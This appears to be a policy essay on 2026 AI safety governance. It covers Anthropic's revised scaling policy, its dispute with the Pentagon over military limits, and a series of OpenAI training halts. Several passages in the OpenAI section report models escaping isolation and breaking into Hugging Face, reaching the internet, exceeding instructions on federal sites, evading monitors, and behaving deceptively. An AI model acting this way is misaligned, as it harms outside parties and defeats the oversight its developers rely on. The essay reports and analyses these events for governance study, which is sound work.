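The July edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), narrows the threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is not met if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes and overall progress stays steady. Anthropic must now show complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all regular staff, but it must also disclose when it has cut something from the public version. In the policy, Anthropic also says it "would strongly consider" pausing even where no commitment applies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on what changed in the policy since the previous report, so readers don't have to compare versions.

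### The case for letting go

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) argued that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were unclear, and stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it could hardly persuade them when it was unsure whether it had crossed one.

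OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version of Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic could not count on them to stop if it did. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. It also pointed out that the research organisation RAND considered the highest level of security against theft impossible for now, and probably unachievable without help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its upper safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

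Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that the pledge was distorting the company's judgement. Staff knew that if they declared a model over one of the upper thresholds, the policy would require a pause or slowdown that could badly damage Anthropic. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models were not that capable, or that the safeguards were on track, though he does not think the company made unreasonable judgements.

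An example with invented numbers shows why he might worry. Suppose that declaring a threshold crossed would force a company to pause and cost it $5 billion. If it has crossed the threshold and says nothing, it will lose $8 billion through accidents and scandal. A company that cares only about money will stay silent until it thinks there is at least a 62.5 per cent chance that it has crossed. If a declaration requires only more monitoring and a frank report, at a cost of $0.5 billion, the company will make one once it puts that chance at just over 6 per cent.

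Events in November 2026 fit this argument. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic amended its share prospectus to say it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. It based this on what it expected from future models, because it did not think its newest released model had met the threshold. Anthropic may have found this easier to say because the finding no longer forced it to pause. But it also had a legal reason to be frank with prospective investors, and it had reworded the threshold twice since February. Another remedy for distorted judgement is to keep the penalty and let an outsider decide whether the company has met the threshold.

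### Embarrassment as a management tool

In 2023, Karnofsky had helped METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, develop the idea of such policies. He expected companies to work hard to meet standards they had publicly linked to safety, because missing one would be embarrassing, but he did not expect them to treat the policies as unbreakable.

Karnofsky's best evidence concerns jailbreaks, ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Level 3 required Anthropic to make its models hard to trick into helping with chemical or biological weapons. He says researchers gave priority to Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check what users ask and what the model answers, largely because the policy put pressure on them. Other teams then had to run the filters cheaply in live products, deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and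 get partners who sold the models to use the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities, but the executive responsible for the policy had grounds to insist because the company had publicly adopted the goal.

Publication also discouraged backsliding. After Anthropic published a report on its level 3 safeguards, staff discussing a change would point out that they'd have to explain it in the next report. Karnofsky thinks the pressure came mostly from everyone knowing that the company had declared a goal and that its leaders supported it, and only partly from the threat of a pause. If he is right, Anthropic can drop the threat and keep most of the benefit. But until February 2026 its staff worked under both the declared goal and the threat, so his experience can't show how much each contributed.

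Karnofsky is not a neutral witness, since he led the rewrite and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. We also can't compare Anthropic with a version of itself that never had the policy. Still, the safeguards had some commercial cost. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports Dario Amodei's claim that rivals sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point against it. A company that thought only of its customers would probably have relaxed them. Amodei also says that Anthropic has blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons, so it might have kept the safeguards strict even without a pledge.

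The policy's benefits for security were less clear. Karnofsky credits it with a larger security effort, but worries that Anthropic concentrated on protecting model weights and neglected duller measures that would have guarded against more kinds of attack. If a company chooses a public goal badly, the goal can lead it to put effort in the wrong place.

The roadmap offers an early test of whether public goals work without the threat of a pause. One goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic rewards for reporting them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic had been only moderately confident of success, so the goal was not trivial. But the company chooses goals it thinks are achievable and grades its own results, and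 this goal did not require it to give up a product. Its success is therefore evidence that an organisation will work harder on something it has announced, but not that it would hold back a profitable model.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic within the AI safety community, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He says they compared it to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast to resist the Sirens, and told him to hold Anthropic to it. Habryka argues that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the conditions whenever it likes. An Anthropic researcher who had defended the policy replied that it had clearly set out when the company would pause, and that whether the company might later rewrite it was a separate question. But it is hard for someone who relied on the pledge to separate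 the two questions.

Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed for revision and that METR's original proposal included an escape clause for a race with careless rivals. He says he never expected or wanted one company to stop while others carried on. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. The early texts only partly support him. Anthropic could always revise the policy, but its 2023 exception was for emergencies, and the broader exception for competitors came a year later.

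Other critics say people chose jobs because of the pledge. Karnofsky thinks there is probably some truth in this, but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. Habryka sees greater harm in the policies that people chose to support. In his account, most of the AI safety field put its effort into dangerous-capability tests and if-then commitments instead of campaigning for direct limits on AI development. He guesses this took about 60 per cent of the field's talent and money, an estimate others think is too high. Karnofsky answers that governments were even less interested in direct limits. If he is right, the field lost less by relying on companies' promises than Habryka believes.

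Anthropic does not seem to have broken the policy's own rules. Its board could approve changes, and the company had not declared that any model had crossed a threshold for which it lacked the required safeguards. But it did retreat by weakening a public commitment that its own staff had described as binding. People who believed those staff have a fair complaint, even if the written policy committed the company to less than they thought.

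Researchers at GovAI, an AI governance institute, were cautiously favourable. They conclude in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow. They welcome the roadmap and the Risk Reports, although both rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. They worry most that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. Karnofsky thinks there is little to lose, because he does not believe such a policy would make any leading company pause for long on its own.

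The argument continued in October, when Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI included version 3 in a list of nine complaints about Anthropic. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled three of the other matters better, but defended the new policy as necessary flexibility. He also listed choices that he said had cost the company money and made AI safer. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that those choices carried substantial costs, but he calls the company "frustrating" and thinks it could be the best available developer and still not be good enough.

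### What the retreat cost

The documented costs are mostly reputational. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised the change, and WBUR reported their criticism to a general audience. Calvin's post shows that close observers still held the change against Anthropic eight months later. But a leaked draft of an AI safety bill had prompted his criticism, and the change was only one complaint on a long list.

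Nobody surveyed these observers before and after the change, so we can't say how much trust Anthropic lost. Some critics already had little trust in Anthropic and had expected it to weaken its commitments. People who had defended the policy to others had more reason to feel let down, and at least one supporter of the 2023 approach has said Habryka's view of it aged better.

Staff departures show no clear sign of an audience cost. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, mentions that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, saying that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Trent does not connect this warning about the technology with the pause pledge. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some particular responsible practice. If so, dropping such a practice should lose the company some candidates,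 but no figures show whether this happened.

Customers and investors do not seem to have punished the company either. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Anthropic had two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public by September. Such fast growth could hide a modest loss of business. But the commercial losses Amodei describes came from cautious choices, such as strict safeguards and a delayed release, not from weakening a promise. No new law or official inquiry has been traced to the revision.

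Other harms are only predictions so far. GovAI feared that other companies would imitate Anthropic, and Meta may have done so when it dropped its own promise to stop two months after Anthropic's change. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already loosened their wording in 2025, so the trend had begun before then. Karnofsky says regulators might decide that companies' statements about safety are cheap talk and not worth turning into law, or they might conclude that companies cannot keep the risks low without regulation.

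People may also be less likely to believe Anthropic the next time it promises restraint. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted Amodei's appeals for slower progress with evidence that his company was developing its AI twice as fast as the year before. Readers might have doubted him anyway, but he could no longer point to a general commitment to pause when safeguards were not ready.

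### Why the reaction was mild

Advance notice can't explain much of it, because the public first saw version 3.0 on the day it took effect. Anthropic had always described the policy as a living document, however, and Karnofsky had been pushing for the change inside the company for about a year.

The company did give detailed reasons. In the survey experiments, new information and expert agreement restored most of a leader's lost approval. Anthropic had something like both in the ambiguous test results and GovAI's qualified support. Its excuse was less clear-cut than the one in the surveys, because Karnofsky wrote that the poor prospects for regulation were not new and that he mainly wanted to correct flaws in the policy's design.

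Anthropic also kept its level 3 safeguards, so the change did not immediately reduce users' protection. It offered new reports and goals in place of the old promise, which gave sympathetic observers something to praise. In the same week, it refused the Pentagon's terms for military use of its models, which probably drew attention away from the policy change and made the company look less willing to give in.

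The timing probably mattered most. Anthropic changed the policy before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word, so there was no dangerous model for customers or legislators to object to. Karnofsky considered waiting until the conflict arose, but thought a last-minute change would look much worse and encourage other companies to abandon their promises when they became inconvenient. He may be right, but changing early also let Anthropic avoid the moment when a penalty would have been heaviest, so we can infer little from the mild reaction about how severe the penalty for an open breach would have been.

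### Pausing without a pledge

Anthropic has held models back since it gave up the commitment. According to Amodei, it had its powerful Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting.

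On 30 November the company went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause does not cover training. Amodei still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

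These delays support Karnofsky's view that a company can show restraint without binding itself in advance. They are less useful to anyone who needs to know beforehand what Anthropic will do. A competitor might slow down if it were sure that Anthropic would too, but Amodei describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and only hopes to formalise them over time. Until they are formalised, the competitor has to rely on Anthropic's judgement about when to start releasing models again.

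## The dispute over military use of AI in 2026

In February 2026, the same week that Anthropic gave up its general commitment to pause, it refused to lift two limits on how the American military could use its model Claude. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts, and the government tried to stop every federal agency and defence contractor from dealing with the company. The case is unusually informative because a court has released many of the private emails, so we can compare what Anthropic told the Pentagon before the dispute became public with what it did afterwards.

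### Two limits and a deadline

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms of use were looser for the military than for ordinary customers, allowing, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill people without a human decision. In July 2025, with both limits in force, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

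The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. If the military had ignored the limits, the company would probably have found out only from a leak.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei defended these limits in a series of emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, starting on 4 December. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. Michael called the limits "just not workable" and offered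 Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026).

By January both sides were also making their case in public. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Amodei called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments in a long published essay. Newspapers also began to report on the negotiations.

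On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on Friday the 27th to accept all lawful uses. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Hegseth said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security, and force it to supply Claude without the limits. It is hard to reconcile treating the company as a danger with treating it as indispensable.

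Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then announced the label and barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

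### Two labels in two courts

Hegseth applied the label under two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. So far it has won in one and lost in the other.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled most of them unlawful on 27 August. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin was unconvinced. The Pentagon had given the company a top-secret clearance while the two limits were in force. Michael was also still trading draft contracts with Amodei, and wrote "I think we are very close here" on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal decision.

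Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment. She also found that the law did not let Hegseth ban contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without saying anything in public. But Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record before the dispute reached the press.

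The second label is based on a 2018 law about the security of federal purchasing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the label because it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the label by two votes to one. The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job.

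Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the court had not decided by 20 November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the court will probably agree, since it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but Lin's ruling prevents the wider boycott. Reporters expected the government to appeal against that ruling too.

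The label did some damage before Lin first blocked it. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with the company, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

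The government, which was both a customer and the most powerful member of the audience, punished Anthropic for refusing to retreat. None of this was an audience cost, because Anthropic had kept its word. If Lin is right about the motive, the government punished the company largely because the refusal was public. Publicity can therefore increase the penalty for keeping a red line as well as the penalty for abandoning it. The standard audience cost models leave out the first effect.

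The government's need for the technology limited the punishment. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes how defence leaders realised that Anthropic had become indispensable to them. In April, while the Pentagon was defending the label in court, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI

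The Pentagon mainly argued that a private company should not dictate how the armed forces make lawful decisions. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that authority over military operations belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. This argument rests on a democratic principle, since a president, unlike Amodei, can be removed by voters who dislike his conduct of a war.

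Michael also had a practical worry. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in early December he asked Amodei whether the military could use Claude to stop missiles heading for the United States, and that the answer outraged him. Michael later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. That would be absurd during an attack. But the two sides gave starkly different accounts of their discussion of such an emergency, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026). Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its terms of use.

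The principle is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but a much weaker reason to ban a company from unrelated business. Nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to switch, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it replace Claude. A promise to obey the law offers limited reassurance about surveillance because, as Amodei pointed out to Michael, American law permits some of it. Congress could tighten the law, but until it does, a company that thinks the law is inadequate can only decline to sell its product for surveillance.

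The government made a stronger argument that it has to trust whoever supplies an AI model. At a hearing in July, its lawyers said that such models are too vast and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate like hardware. But that would apply equally to a competitor's model, unless Anthropic's refusal made the company more likely to tamper with its own. Michael's financial disclosures show that he held stock in xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, which gives Anthropic's supporters another reason for suspicion.

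### OpenAI's deal and the backlash

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told his staff on 26 February that the company shared Anthropic's limits. The next evening OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, hours after the government had punished Anthropic for its stance (Huamani 2026, in *Judge*).

The agreement let the military use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, the wording that Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI said the agreement still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. For this, OpenAI relied on references to existing laws and Pentagon policies, and on technical safeguards that it would run itself. Amodei, who was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract, dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that leaked a few days later.

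Many ChatGPT users reacted before anyone outside the negotiations could study the terms. The market-research firm Sensor Tower estimated that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 per cent on Saturday 28 February from the day before, and that one-star reviews rose by 775 per cent. That day Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American App Store.

These percentages describe a change from one day to the next, so they don't measure how many people left. If, hypothetically, one user in 1,000 deletes the app on a normal day, a rise of 295 per cent means about four in 1,000 deleted it that Saturday. Posting a one-star review takes even less effort, and people can do it without giving up the product.

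Claude's popularity also had other causes. Anthropic had advertised during the Super Bowl on 8 February, with commercials that mocked advertising in chatbots, and the app had been climbing the charts for weeks. The dispute then made Claude headline news, which would have attracted some curious people whatever they thought of autonomous weapons. Sensor Tower estimated that American downloads of Claude rose by 37 per cent on the Friday, which was mostly over before OpenAI announced its deal, and by a further 51 per cent on the Saturday. The sudden jump in ChatGPT uninstalls is harder to explain without the deal, since advertising for Claude gave people no particular reason to delete ChatGPT that day.

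Even so, the uninstalls aren't clear evidence of an audience cost. Altman's earlier support for Anthropic's limits may have made the deal look worse, but some people would have left any company that signed such an agreement.

There is little sign that the shift did OpenAI lasting commercial harm. Sensor Tower's weekend figures don't show how many people later reinstalled ChatGPT, and deleting an app does not cancel a subscription. Anthropic's revenue grew very quickly in the following months, but it had been growing quickly before the dispute, and most of it came from businesses rather than from people downloading an app. By August both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

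The backlash had a clearer effect on the contract. On 2 March, three days after announcing the deal, Altman said OpenAI would amend it and admitted that the announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Under the new wording, the Pentagon would not intentionally use OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Altman added that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use the system without a further change to the contract. The amendment changed much less on autonomous weapons, where OpenAI still relied mainly on existing law and policy.

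OpenAI faced pressure from its customers and its employees. Less than two weeks later, some OpenAI employees joined Google employees in filing a court brief in support of Anthropic. Altman may have cared more about his employees than about the app's ratings, because unhappy researchers can leave for a competitor.

### Why Anthropic refused

Publicity can't explain why Anthropic first insisted on the two limits. They had been in its military terms from the start, and the company was already defending them in private emails in early December, before the press coverage began. The emails give specific reasons, such as the way Claude behaves in unusual situations, and read as though Amodei believed them.

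A company might say the same things to get a better deal, though. Anthropic's other behaviour is more persuasive. It gave up most of its restrictions, which suggests that the two it kept were especially important to it. Amodei's offers to help replace Claude suggest that he was willing to lose the contract, although threatening to walk away is also a standard bargaining tactic.

Losing the contract alone would not have hurt Anthropic much. It was worth $100 million a year, less than 1 per cent of the $14 billion in annualised revenue that the company reported in February, and a fairly mild conviction would have been enough to accept that loss. Hegseth's threat of 24 February put billions at risk, so the refusal two days later is much better evidence that Anthropic's leaders cared about the limits. But by then the dispute was very public and giving way would have been humiliating, so fear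 of an audience could also explain the refusal.

Anthropic may also have doubted that Hegseth would follow through. He was threatening to treat the company as both a saboteur and a vital supplier, and the military was relying on Claude.

Events after the break suggest that the company's public stand had not made compromise impossible. Amodei was negotiating again by 5 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that later that month, many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei believed the two sides had come very close to a deal that should have satisfied both, and were pressing him to revive the talks quietly. A company that mainly wanted applause for its defiance would have had less reason to keep seeking a deal.

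The same report gives some reason to doubt that Amodei refused because his staff would have rebelled. Many of the people around him wanted an agreement, though presumably one that preserved the limits in some form. Anthropic told the court that abandoning the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and employees who had joined for that purpose might well have left if the company had given them up entirely. This plausibly worried Amodei, but the emails and court papers contain little direct evidence of it.

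Customers' approval is the weakest explanation for Anthropic's refusal. Downloads surged mostly after the company refused, and although it may have hoped for such a surge, the business customers who provided most of its revenue were more worried than impressed.

The most plausible account is that the two limits survived the private talks because of conviction, and that publicity then made it harder for either side to accept ambiguous wording. Hegseth had also limited his own room to compromise by announcing that the Pentagon's position "will never waver" and that his decision was final, while his under secretary was still looking for language both sides could sign. Each side had made it hard for itself to back down, as rival governments can in a crisis.

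### What made a retreat easy to see

Anthropic's two limits were short enough to fit in a headline. Most people have never read a safety framework, but they can understand "no mass surveillance of Americans." Hegseth's demand that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" without exceptions was just as simple. If Anthropic had agreed, it would have given up both limits, and it could not have presented the change as a routine policy update.

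The deadline mattered because it let Hegseth, rather than Anthropic, choose when Anthropic's pledge would be tested. A company revising its own safety framework can pick a quiet moment and publish its reasons with the new text. Here, journalists knew days in advance that Anthropic would have to answer by Friday afternoon. Silence would not have helped Anthropic either, since Hegseth had said he would treat anything short of agreement as a refusal.

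OpenAI's decision then showed the public that a leading AI company could accept the Pentagon's wording, which made Anthropic's refusal look like a real choice. Customers annoyed by OpenAI's decision could replace ChatGPT with Claude in a few minutes at no cost. A hospital or bank that has built its software around one company's model can't switch nearly as easily.

Yet this visibility concerned only what the companies signed. Outsiders have no practical way to check how the military uses either company's models on classified networks, and Anthropic itself could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. A company could also have hidden a retreat in the contract's wording. Shortly before the talks collapsed, Amodei complained that the Pentagon's proposed language seemed to "completely remove our redlines". If he had signed it, Anthropic could still have announced that its limits remained in place,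 and the public could not have known otherwise without seeing the contract.

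## OpenAI's danger thresholds and the halts of 2026

OpenAI halted or delayed work on its most capable models several times between July and October 2026. Unlike Anthropic at that point, it still had a published rule to stop development at a certain level of danger. The halts therefore give some idea of how such a rule affects a company close to that level, although most of the evidence is OpenAI's own account.

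### What the framework promised

OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, in December 2023. The second version (2025) covers three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI moved risks from persuasion, which the first version had covered, to other policies.

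A model reaches "High" if it makes an existing danger significantly worse. OpenAI may develop such a model under suitable security, but before releasing it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model reaches "Critical" if it creates a danger with no ready precedent, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human help. For such a model, OpenAI must have safeguards during development too, even if it never plans to release it.

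OpenAI promises to "halt further development" only until it has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 text describes the standard for High but leaves the one for Critical to be written later. OpenAI could therefore end a halt by writing the Critical standard, though it would then have to meet it. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a model is Critical. An internal group reviews the tests and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can reject.

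The 2025 version also introduced the exception that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements, with a public announcement, if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* took this as a sign of growing competitive pressure. Another passage has the internal group consider the risk from rivals' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, but requires no announcement. OpenAI could therefore lower its standard in response to a rival's carelessness without anyone outside the company knowing.

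### Five halts

The first three halts mostly affected a model called Astra and reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | Reason it gave | Did a published threshold require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to August | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks | An attack by its models on another company, and early evidence about Astra | Probably not |
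| From 7 August | Astra work that fell short of new security rules | Astra might be Critical | Partly |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | It wanted safer conditions and more evidence of good behaviour | Unclear |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and testing of its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | No, only a review |
| Announced 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short on safety | Outsiders can't tell |

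The attack was on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were taking an internal cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards. They got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems, which nobody had told them to target.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the announcement of 18 August, attributes the two-week pause to both the attack and the early evidence about Astra. The order of events suggests that the attack mattered more. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the pause followed the attack, and Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) places the pause in July. OpenAI did not conclude that Astra might be Critical until 7 August.

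In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited the framework, repeated its definition of Critical, and said it could not rule out that Astra met that definition. It therefore paused any work on Astra that did not yet satisfy stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. Of the five halts, this one has the clearest link to a published threshold.

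If Astra had definitely been Critical, the framework might have required more. OpenAI was still working out its new security requirements in August, so it had arguably not yet specified a Critical standard, and some of Astra's training carried on. It confirmed the rating only on 1 September, in the same post in which it declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release. So OpenAI never publicly called a model Critical while lacking a standard for handling it. The timing may be innocent, since testing takes time and OpenAI took precautions before it was sure. But a company that controls when it confirms a rating can time the confirmation so that it never has to stop.

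OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving prohibited help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor and that it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. Since monitoring was one of the main safeguards, an outside reviewer might have disagreed that the safeguards were sufficient, but the 2025 framework contained no Critical standard for the reviewer to apply.

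OpenAI had written in that framework that it expected to update it before any model reached Critical. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting the document on 18 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra under the 2025 definition. Because it had said only that it expected to make the update, this was more a missed forecast than a broken promise. Still, the missing standard would naturally have gone in that update.

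OpenAI began the September pause because a model in training found a gap in the restrictions meant to keep it off the internet, not because a model had crossed a capability threshold. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its "safety case", a structured argument that the training was safe, had assumed the model could not do this. OpenAI stopped that run first and later extended the pause to its other most capable models. The framework calls for a review when there is evidence that safeguards are not working, though one could argue that it bars OpenAI from training a Critical model without adequate safeguards.

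A failed assumption may be a better trigger for a pause than a capability threshold. People can argue for weeks about whether a model is Critical, but whether it reached the internet is much easier to establish. The public would still depend on OpenAI to report the failure.

Even less is known about the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. The framework lists a model's reliability in following instructions as a possible safeguard, so the framework could have justified the decision. But without a published passing score, outsiders can't tell whether the model was unusually bad or OpenAI had become stricter.

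### Why OpenAI stopped

Sam Altman did appeal to an earlier commitment in August, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities seemed to be outstripping safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). One would expect him to write this if consistency pressure or fear of an audience had influenced him, but it is also a convenient way to present a decision he had made for other reasons. The promise he recalled also depended on the company's own judgement.

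OpenAI also had practical reasons to stop. The models that attacked Hugging Face also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, which it would have had to repair with or without a framework. It may also have feared lawsuits if a second company was attacked in the same way, although its statements don't mention this. Much of the public alarm was about the attack itself, so even if that alarm pushed OpenAI to stop, it would not have been an audience cost.

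Members of Congress also pressed for action after the attack. They introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut down their models, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. In September, OpenAI announced its wider pause only hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. The White House probably had less influence, since President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

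Employees may have influenced OpenAI's decision to pause by September. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) mentions resignations and warnings from former researchers, and says that at a staff meeting Altman had discussed pausing jointly with rivals. Siddiqui also points to a shortage of computing power. Astra was so popular that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, and a pause in training might free some capacity for customers. That could have made the September pause easier to accept, but it can't explain the August ones, because Astra was not yet on sale.

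Anthropic, which offers a rough comparison, also found that its models had breached real systems during testing. In August it said that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Only OpenAI still had a general rule about halting, so the difference fits the idea that a written rule makes a company more likely to stop. But the incidents and the models also differed, and Anthropic paused new releases in November even though no rule required it.

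From this evidence, I think the threshold influenced what OpenAI did with Astra in August, while incidents and private judgement explain most of the rest.

### Whether the new rules are stricter

Before the attack, OpenAI did not monitor every training run in which a model could use tools. By 18 August it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated only High. OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm was false.

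OpenAI extended this approach in the autumn. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets rules for research, staff use and public release, with a review before a model moves to the next stage. Frontier training now takes place without live internet access. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a run stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

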